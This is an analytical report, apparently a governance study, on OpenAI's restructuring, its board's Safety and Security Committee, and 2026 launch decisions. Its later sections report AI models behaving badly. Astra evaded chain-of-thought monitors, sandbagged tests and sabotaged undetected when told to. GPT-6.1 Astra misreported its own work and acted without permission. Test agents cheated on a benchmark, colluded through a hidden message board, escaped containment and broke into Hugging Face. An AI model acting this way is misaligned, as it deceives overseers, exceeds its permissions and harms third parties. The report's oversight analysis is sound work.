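The agreements are a signed memorandum with California and a Statement of No Objection from Delaware, and their conditions are nearly identical. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and OpenAI accepted limits on how it would work.

The nonprofit's control lasts as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. Besides appointing and removing the company's directors, the nonprofit must approve certain decisions in writing. The California Attorney General's memorandum lists six:

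- changing the company's governance guidelines
- changing its mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating or issuing other shares that vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions, including for acquisitions
- changing the company's rules in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The company's certificate of incorporation requires that only the mission count in safety and security decisions. This rule applies to the company's board as well as everything the SSC does. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not extending to other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. In those decisions, a PBC's board chooses how to weigh the competing interests (Claims Journal, 2026).

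The company and the nonprofit had to sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum also lets the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release. The nonprofit must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The committee's chair and one other director may serve only on the nonprofit's board.

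Only independent directors may sit on the company's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, so Altman cannot serve on them. The company must also report publicly on its mission every year. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware law does not require PBCs to do this, so the condition could give outsiders information they would not otherwise get.

Some of the conditions are weaker than they look. California's memorandum requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it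 would have to be to bind the company legally.

The states also arranged to stay informed. Members of one nonprofit board committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and the company's senior executives every quarter. The officials may therefore hear from management more often than from the directors who are meant to oversee it. Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court decides disputes between them about it.

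These terms put pressure on directors as well as executives. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the nonprofit's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A director who always defers to management therefore takes a legal risk, although no attorney general is known to have brought such a case against OpenAI's directors.

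### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | Not required | In safety and security decisions |
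| Majority of independent directors | Promised | Not required | Required |
| Control over artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit got much more in October than it would have under the reported plan, and only part of the improvement came from OpenAI's growth. At the October valuation of $500 billion, a stake of 9–19% would have been worth about $44 billion to $96 billion, so raising the share to 26% added about $35 billion to $86 billion. Jennings had made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of her three priorities, and Musk's bid had given the directors a figure to exceed. The directors may also have bargained hard, but how much each factor contributed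 is not public.

Whether 26% was a fair exchange for the old rights depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have taken effect once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in total. If it paid out that much, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received just over $1 trillion under the old terms and $520 billion under the new ones. The old terms are better for the nonprofit once payouts exceed about $1.3 trillion, roughly a third above the level where the caps take effect.

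This example leaves out the warrant and any later dilution, and OpenAI has never disclosed the real caps. But it shows that the nonprofit gained a great deal if OpenAI is merely very successful, and gave up most of the profit if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company has ever been. OpenAI had presented the caps as a way to make sure humanity benefited in that second case.

The nonprofit also lost its special authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property had excluded it. Neither arrangement still holds. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", but concedes that the old promise might have been hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

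The nonprofit's stake has since grown in value but probably shrunk as a share of the company. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's 26% fell to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. The share could fall again, because OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own contribution would be new shares or come from existing holders such as the nonprofit.

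### The states' part and the board's part

The order of events supports the view that the states, more than the board, preserved the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 the directors had the legal power to insist on that control, yet OpenAI's plan dropped it. OpenAI restored it only after two state attorneys general, who could sue, had pressed for it. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general required most of the improvements on the original plan, and *The OpenAI Governance Transition* likewise describes the main protections as concessions they extracted.

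The signature on the California memorandum is also significant because the agreement was meant to protect the nonprofit's authority over the for-profit business, yet a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, part of that business, signed it on the nonprofit's behalf. Related organisations often share lawyers, and the nonprofit may have had nobody else to sign, since it did not make its first full-time hires until March 2026.

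OpenAI can reply that the directors negotiated these terms and accepted them freely. California's promise not to object depended on the nonprofit board's approval, so the directors could have refused the deal and kept the old structure, though OpenAI might then have lost part of SoftBank's money. By approving the deal, they accepted legal limits on themselves that management had not originally proposed.

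The reply is most convincing about the SSC. The California Attorney General's memorandum says that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. The other powers it lists for the committee come from a written consent that the board adopted on 15 September 2024, more than three weeks before Jennings opened her review. So the directors had created much of this authority themselves, and the states made it harder to remove.

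They may also have made it clearer. OpenAI had said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board", a phrase the memorandum leaves out. Delaware's conditions require the committee to stay with the nonprofit and "not be moved to the PBC", which suggests that someone had at least considered moving it.

Credit therefore probably differs by term. The attorneys general seem mainly responsible for keeping the nonprofit in control, though OpenAI's wish to avoid a takeover probably helped. The board deserves more credit for the SSC, but neither it nor the attorneys general preserved the profit caps.

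Some directors may also have welcomed the states' pressure. A director who privately wanted the nonprofit to keep control could have told management and investors that the attorneys general left no choice. Board minutes from the spring of 2025 could show whether anyone argued for nonprofit control before the states demanded it. Without those minutes, the restructuring is weak evidence that the board constrained management, although it is good evidence that someone did.

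*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes, more pessimistically, that all three ultimately settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of "financial interest", whatever their legal structure. The end of the profit caps fits this conclusion well, but the survival of nonprofit control fits it less well, unless investors accepted that control because they did not expect the nonprofit to use it against them.

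### Compliance after a year

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the conditions. The table gives its ratings, with Christiano's later appointment added.

| Condition | Rating in September 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Both headquarters stay in California | Compliant | OpenAI remains in San Francisco |
| Nonprofit controls the company through Class N shares | Compliant | It still holds them |
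| Company and nonprofit have the same mission | Compliant | No announced change since the restructuring |
| Company publishes the Charter | Compliant | It is on OpenAI's website |
| Nonprofit's directors serve the mission and the public | Presumed compliant | No announced change to their duties |
| Charitable assets stay in California | Presumed compliant | No sign that they have moved |
| Nonprofit approves six kinds of major decision | Presumed compliant | No sign of any without approval |
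| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule exists, but the incidents of 2026 raise doubts about how OpenAI applies it |
| SSC belongs to the nonprofit and has an approval right | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
| SSC's chair serves only the nonprofit and can observe the company's board | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still the chair |
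| SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had formally requested delays |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers | Partially compliant | It added protections, but Florida has sued, alleging they are inadequate |
| Company gives the nonprofit staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | The agreement is not public, and no oversight staff are known |
| A second director serves only the nonprofit | To be determined | Met on 9 September |
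| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Depends on how strictly one defines independence |
| Independent committees for audit, pay and nominations | Uncertain | No public confirmation that they exist |
| Annual public report | To be determined | None by early September |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | Nothing about them is public |
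| 21 days' notice of certain major changes | Presumed compliant | No known change that required it |
| Annual training for dual-board directors | Presumed compliant | No public confirmation |

The group could confirm that OpenAI had met only five of the 20 conditions, and Christiano's appointment makes six. It did not find that OpenAI had definitely broken any. It rated eight conditions "presumed compliant", which mostly means that nobody outside OpenAI has seen evidence either way.

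Anyone can check most of the confirmed conditions, such as where the headquarters are and whether the Charter is online. The conditions that matter most for oversight usually depend on private contracts, meetings and judgements. The attorneys general know more than the public. For example, OpenAI had to give California the contract that contains the SSC's approval right, so Bonta's office could say whether its terms are as strong as the memorandum suggests.

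Critics dispute the rating for the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025, omitted "safely" from the mission statement, where it had appeared in every earlier filing. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission. But the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and a description on a tax form does not amend the certificate. The change may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it does not by itself break the agreement or alter what directors must consider.

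### The annual report

The memorandum gives no date for the company's first annual report, but Not For Private Gain reasoned that it was due soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. It is unclear whether the company has published the report since the group's assessment.

Even if the report is on time, it might contain little about oversight. The condition requires it to demonstrate progress toward the mission, which OpenAI could do by listing scientific discoveries and charitable grants. The condition doesn't mention the SSC, its support staff or disagreements between directors and management. The company also writes the report, so any account of how well the nonprofit supervises management would come from management itself.

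The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) from OpenAI's rival Anthropic is also mostly a self-assessment, but it ends with a commentary from the trust that helps oversee the company. OpenAI could similarly give the SSC a few pages of its own. Without revealing technical secrets, the committee could say how often it had asked for changes and whether it had received the information it wanted.

### The outcome of Musk v. Altman

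Musk's lawsuit could have undone the restructuring. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. He asked the court to end OpenAI's for-profit status and remove Altman from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* called the case an existential threat to OpenAI.

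On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jurors did not rule on the accusations themselves (The Decoder, 2026).

OpenAI's structure therefore survived, but the jury did not decide whether the move to a for-profit business had betrayed the charity's purpose. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

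The verdict leaves the attorney-general agreements as the main legal protection for the nonprofit's role. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the nonprofit had about $200 billion in assets and operated under the oversight of two state attorneys general, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. This suggests that OpenAI regards state supervision as a more convincing reassurance than its directors' vigilance, though it is not an admission that the board is weak, because lawyers say what they think will persuade a jury.

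### Whether the nonprofit's control would survive a listing

A stock-market listing would not automatically end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit keeps its approval rights as long as it holds its Class N shares, which are not affected by selling ordinary shares to the public. The California Attorney General's memorandum stays in effect until OpenAI and the state agree in writing to end it.

The nonprofit could still give up some of its powers, perhaps because banks or large investors asked for a simpler structure. It would have to give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in the Class N rights. The memorandum does not let the state veto such a change, but Bonta or a successor could use that time to study it and, if necessary, go to court. The nonprofit's board would decide whether to consent,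 and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that wanted the listing.

The SSC's approval right is less secure than the Class N powers because it depends on a contract that outsiders have not seen. The nonprofit and the company could presumably agree to amend it. They would have to send California any material amendment, and they could not remove the power to halt releases without breaking the memorandum, but they might be able to narrow what counts as a safety decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would continue after a listing.

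New shares would also dilute the nonprofit's votes. With its original 26% stake, the nonprofit could keep a company director in place unless about 90% of the other shares voted for removal. If its stake has fallen to 22.3%, that threshold is about 86%. If a listing then created new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the nonprofit would hold about 20%, and the threshold would fall to about 83%. Investors would still find removal difficult.

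Lawsuits might change the directors' position more than votes would. Under Delaware law, stockholders who want to sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit must together own at least 2% of the shares, which is about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's March valuation. Once a company is listed, $2 million is enough. If OpenAI were listed, many more investors could challenge decisions about prices, products or spending, and some would probably argue that the directors had given the mission too much weight. The mission-only rule should better protect decisions about safety and security, so which decisions OpenAI puts in that category would matter more after a listing.

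## Whether the board has delayed or stopped a launch

Launches are the best place to look for evidence that the board has acted against management's wishes, because its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that there were two formal requests for delay, but outsiders do not know which models they affected. For the launches that critics object to most, either the board's role is unknown or the committee did not yet exist.

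### How OpenAI releases a model

The rules are in the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

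A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's abilities and summarise the results in a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff whom management appoints for one-year terms, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as having experts try to misuse the model.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
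4. Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He can accept the remaining risk, reject the group's advice or decide without it.
5. The SSC can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The fifth step does not require the committee to vote, so under the framework a launch can go ahead if the committee says nothing. A drug company, by contrast, cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it.

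The unpublished contract behind the committee's approval right may be stricter than OpenAI's written policy and require the committee's explicit consent to some releases. OpenAI's practice may also be stricter. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major releases, and Kolter has referred to a "final review" of models, so the directors probably see the biggest launches in advance. It is unclear whether they see smaller ones.

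The framework is also out of date about who can stop a release. It gives the board, on which Altman has a vote, the power to reverse a release decision, whereas the attorney-general agreements let the committee itself require safeguards or halt a release. The agreements presumably prevail, but an employee who read only the framework would not learn how much authority the committee has.

Management also has the main say over changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and Altman or his delegate decides. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the SSC would have to approve its criteria for launching models. There seems to be no public record of whether the committee approved the version of the framework published seven months later.

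One provision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. This could weaken the rule that directors may not consider stockholders' profits in safety decisions. Directors must ignore the revenue lost by waiting but may still consider that a competitor has already released a similar model, and in practice both considerations will often support the same launch date.

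### Kolter's testimony

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said its questions or requests for more data before the final review had also caused delays many other times. He said management had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported that the committee had formally delayed models.

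In his published testimony, Kolter does not name the models or say when or why the committee asked for the delays, or how long they lasted. He became chair in September 2024, so both requests presumably came in the 20 months before he testified. That excludes GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched before the committee existed, and Astra, which it released after he testified.

The two requests Kolter described almost certainly happened. There is reason for caution, because he was describing his own committee's work, and testimony that the nonprofit had held back models helped OpenAI's leaders defend themselves against the accusation that they had abandoned the charity's purpose. But he was under oath, and Musk's lawyers had strong reason to look for records that contradicted him. He also gave a specific number, which is easier to disprove than a general assurance that directors take safety seriously.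 Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, accepted the testimony.

It is much less certain that the delays caused management any difficulty. Kolter's description would fit both a three-day delay to finish a test and a three-month delay that let a competitor launch first. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee's authority, that the requests were easy to meet, or that management already had doubts about the models. Executives usually argue when someone threatens an expensive launch, even if they give way in the end, so the lack of argument suggests that the delays were fairly modest.

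The informal delays may be better evidence of how the committee works from month to month. Directors who ask for missing data have probably read what management sent them, and the boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study did much of their monitoring through such requests. The requests may also reflect badly on management if it keeps sending the committee incomplete material.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many models the committee has reviewed, so the rate at which it objects cannot be calculated. If it had reviewed 20, two formal requests would be a rate of 10%, four times the rate at which the Israeli boards disagreed with their chief executives. If it had reviewed 100, the rate would be 2%. These rates are hypothetical, but even 2% would be hard to reconcile with the view that the committee approves everything.

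Kolter also described the staff whose work the committee oversees. Lopatto and Field report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams that include safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy. A few part-time directors cannot check all of that work in detail, so they have to choose which results to question.

### GPT-4o and the missing committee

Critics often cite the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 because OpenAI reportedly compressed its safety testing to meet the launch date. OpenAI said that more than 70 outside experts had taken part in red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. But the complaint was about how long the testing lasted, which the number of experts doesn't show. In the same month, OpenAI listed internal and external testing of models before release among its existing safety practices.

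OpenAI formed the SSC only after announcing the new model (Carrier Management, 2024), so the SSC could not have intervened. The full board was in place and could have asked how long the testing would take. Nothing public shows that it asked, or that anyone told it the schedule was tight.

GPT-4o launched before the committee existed. If the reports about its testing are right, management could rush a launch that spring without any known objection from the directors. This does not show whether today's committee would tolerate the same thing, but complaints about speed continued after the committee's relaunch. In April 2025, The Decoder covered reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

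### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

GPT-5.3-Codex is a fairer test because OpenAI released it in February 2026, when Kolter was chair and the attorney-general agreements were in force. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with the release, and cites a Fortune report that OpenAI disputed a watchdog's claim that it had. No court or regulator seems to have publicly ruled on who was right.

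The law, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. OpenAI has said that in February 2026 it deployed its first model with High cyber capability, which was probably GPT-5.3-Codex. Its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a High-rated cyber model, but describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" the ability to act alone over long periods. This could mean that every High-rated cyber model needs these safeguards, or only one that can also work independently for a long time.

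A safety committee would ideally settle such an ambiguity before a launch. It is not public whether the SSC considered the question, approved the release or even knew that OpenAI's rules allowed two interpretations. GPT-5.3-Codex could be one of the two models whose delay the committee requested. If so, the committee delayed the launch but did not prevent the dispute.

OpenAI may since have made such accusations harder to bring. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its official framework under California's law. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new policy mostly concerns models OpenAI has released to the public, and it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to go beyond what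 the law requires.

If California can now penalise OpenAI only for breaking the narrower policy, the company's managers and the SSC are the main enforcers of the promises found only in the broader one, which makes the committee more important. But the new policy gives the committee a small written role. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates, and the committee receives the important ones "for oversight". For European purposes, the policy also assigns oversight to the directors of an Irish subsidiary.

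### Astra and the Critical threshold

The launch with the fullest public account is that of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Within a month, OpenAI slowed its work on the model, gave it the company's first Critical rating and released it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability and was pausing Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
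| 18 August | It disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It released GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | The press reported that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The Critical rating means that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several of the tests. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that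 nobody had reported. In a separate test, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

OpenAI did slow down, but only partly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the first pause, which applied to internal work that did not meet the stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also said the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

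### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it specifies safeguards and security standards strict enough for that level. The 2025 version contains no such standards. OpenAI wrote there that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Whether OpenAI broke its rule by continuing to develop Astra depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI's 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), listed new controls such as isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption. If that list was the standard, OpenAI only had to pause the work that fell short of it, and it says it did so. If the list was too vague to be a standard, OpenAI should have stopped all development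 of Astra until it wrote something more exact.

The stricter interpretation seems closer to the rule's purpose, which was to decide on safeguards before there was pressure to release a finished model. Not For Private Gain makes a similar criticism, that OpenAI was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI could answer that nobody in April 2025 could have known exactly which controls a model like Astra would require. That is a good reason to revise the policy often, but OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year, and by September 2026 it was 17 months old.

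OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, but it seems not to have published a revision since. On 19 November, Stokel-Walker still described the same division of responsibility between the advisory group and the chief executive. OpenAI therefore appears to have released its first Critical model under a framework that did not define adequate safeguards for such a model.

### The committee's part in Astra

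The SSC had good reason to examine both the release and the interpretation of the rule that permitted it. OpenAI did not mention the committee in any of its four main announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. It described decisions that "we" made, which could include directors. It had mentioned the committee in July, when it announced an investigation into its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

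The directors probably reviewed Astra. Kolter's testimony suggests important models get a final review, and it would be strange to skip it for the most dangerous one so far. They may have approved management's plan as it stood, or demanded some of the pauses themselves. Christiano joined the board six days after the release, so he had no vote on it.

A careful committee would have faced a difficult choice. OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of those tests and Astra in none.

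But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating intentions there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being detected.

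These findings make the reassuring ones harder to interpret. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may recognise the tests, and reading its reasoning is one of the main ways to tell which. On 9 September, OpenAI added a clarification to its detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also explained more fully how Astra's training related to the test in which the model never attacked the security systems. That result would mean less if Astra had been trained on similar situations. The directors may have known all this before the launch, but the public learned it six days after it.

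A conscientious director could still have approved the release. Astra evaded the monitors mostly when told to, OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and defenders could use the model to find flaws before attackers did. Another could reasonably have wanted a few more weeks to study the loss of monitorability. OpenAI has not published either argument, so the release does not show whether the committee weighed them.

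Astra is also limited evidence about the board because management decided to slow down. The slowdown is good evidence that OpenAI will make some sacrifices for safety, but the directors did not overrule anyone unless they insisted on it.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI then went further in late September, when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns during testing. It had planned to launch the model in October. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) described this as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. OpenAI gave up something valuable, because the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

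Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

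This is the clearest known example of OpenAI stopping a launch, but it was an employee who publicly explained the decision, and he or she credited researchers. No known account describes any SSC involvement. The simplest explanation is that the internal process worked and the committee had nothing to stop. The committee may still have influenced the decision if executives expected it to object.

The decision also makes Kolter's account of cooperative executives more believable. Managers who cancel a nearly finished model on their own researchers' advice would probably also accept a modest delay at the committee's request. No one yet knows what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a model that both the researchers and Altman considered ready.

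### The Pentagon contract

Some of OpenAI's most consequential safety decisions may not involve a new model. On 27 February 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had reached a deal with the Pentagon, hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the deal, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose this.

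The timing suggests that the committee had little chance to study the final terms, although directors could have discussed a possible deal earlier. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to consult them, because it has not defined which decisions need the committee's approval.

The Preparedness Framework might have brought the contract to the committee's attention by another route. It applies to an existing model when OpenAI changes the model's deployment so significantly that the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Supplying a model to a military on special terms could be such a change. But in unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, which management appoints, decides whether the framework applies. The directors might therefore never have received a safety review of the contract unless they asked for one.

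## What the board knew and did about the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is a model that can use software and work through long tasks by itself. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorney-general agreements put the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in charge of overseeing safety in "model development and deployment". This clearly gave the committee authority over internal tests as well as releases. OpenAI has since published a detailed timeline of what its agents did, but has not said when its directors learned about any of it.

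### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They were supposed to work separately, but they turned an internal software service into a message board and worked together.

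OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. They took internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

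Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during 2026, so the attack does not by itself show that OpenAI's directors were unusually careless. Not For Private Gain calls the attack "arguably the most serious" of these cases.

### What staff knew and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last column shows what is publicly known about the SSC.

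| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did anyone tell the SSC? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unknown |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the test was not required | Unknown |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the software service, and took it offline | Unknown |
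| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | Unknown |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI had not noticed the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI had not yet recognised its own models |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its agents, and then to their part in the attack | Unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | Yes, OpenAI said it was briefing the committee |

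An internal team saw part of the problem about six weeks before the attack. By 27 June, the staff who investigated the alert knew that agents were using the software service as a message board. Yet the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. If the information had not reached them in eight days, it probably had not reached a committee of part-time directors either, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

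A large company gets so many security alerts that a director who received a message about each would soon stop reading them. Directors should therefore not hear about every alert, and it would mean little if nobody told the SSC about the judgement of 27 June.

The decision to restart on 7 July was much more important. Staff had just found a serious compromise of a service that helped contain the agents, and OpenAI had to decide whether its repairs were good enough to resume testing. Agents were back on the internet within a day. The SSC did not prevent the restart. If it did not know about the decision, OpenAI needs better rules about what to tell directors, and if it did know, the directors need better technical advice.

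OpenAI was also slow to recognise that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, when Hugging Face confirmed that the two companies had found some of the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its disclosure that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert was internal, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to understand what it had found.

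### The rules the committee could have set

Even a well-informed committee would have struggled to stop the attack once it was under way. OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An engineer can stop a test within a day, but part-time directors usually need longer to meet, understand the problem and vote.

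Directors can do more by setting rules in advance. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have required OpenAI to monitor every test of a model with dangerous cyber abilities, or to keep such tests shut down after a containment failure until someone senior had reviewed the cause. OpenAI adopted rules of this kind only after the attack. It now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

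It would therefore be useful to know whether the committee ever asked which internal tests ran without monitoring. If it asked and accepted the gap, its members shared in the mistake. It may instead have been concentrating on releases, if it never asked. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about the committee's work on 12 May, which happened to be the day an agent left the first note on the message board. The examples in his published testimony were about delays to models awaiting final review, though that may only reflect what the lawyers asked him.

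Kolter's right to the information that the company gives its directors is also limited. It protects him if management tells the other directors something and leaves him out, but not if staff never tell management or management tells no director.

### Who oversaw the investigation

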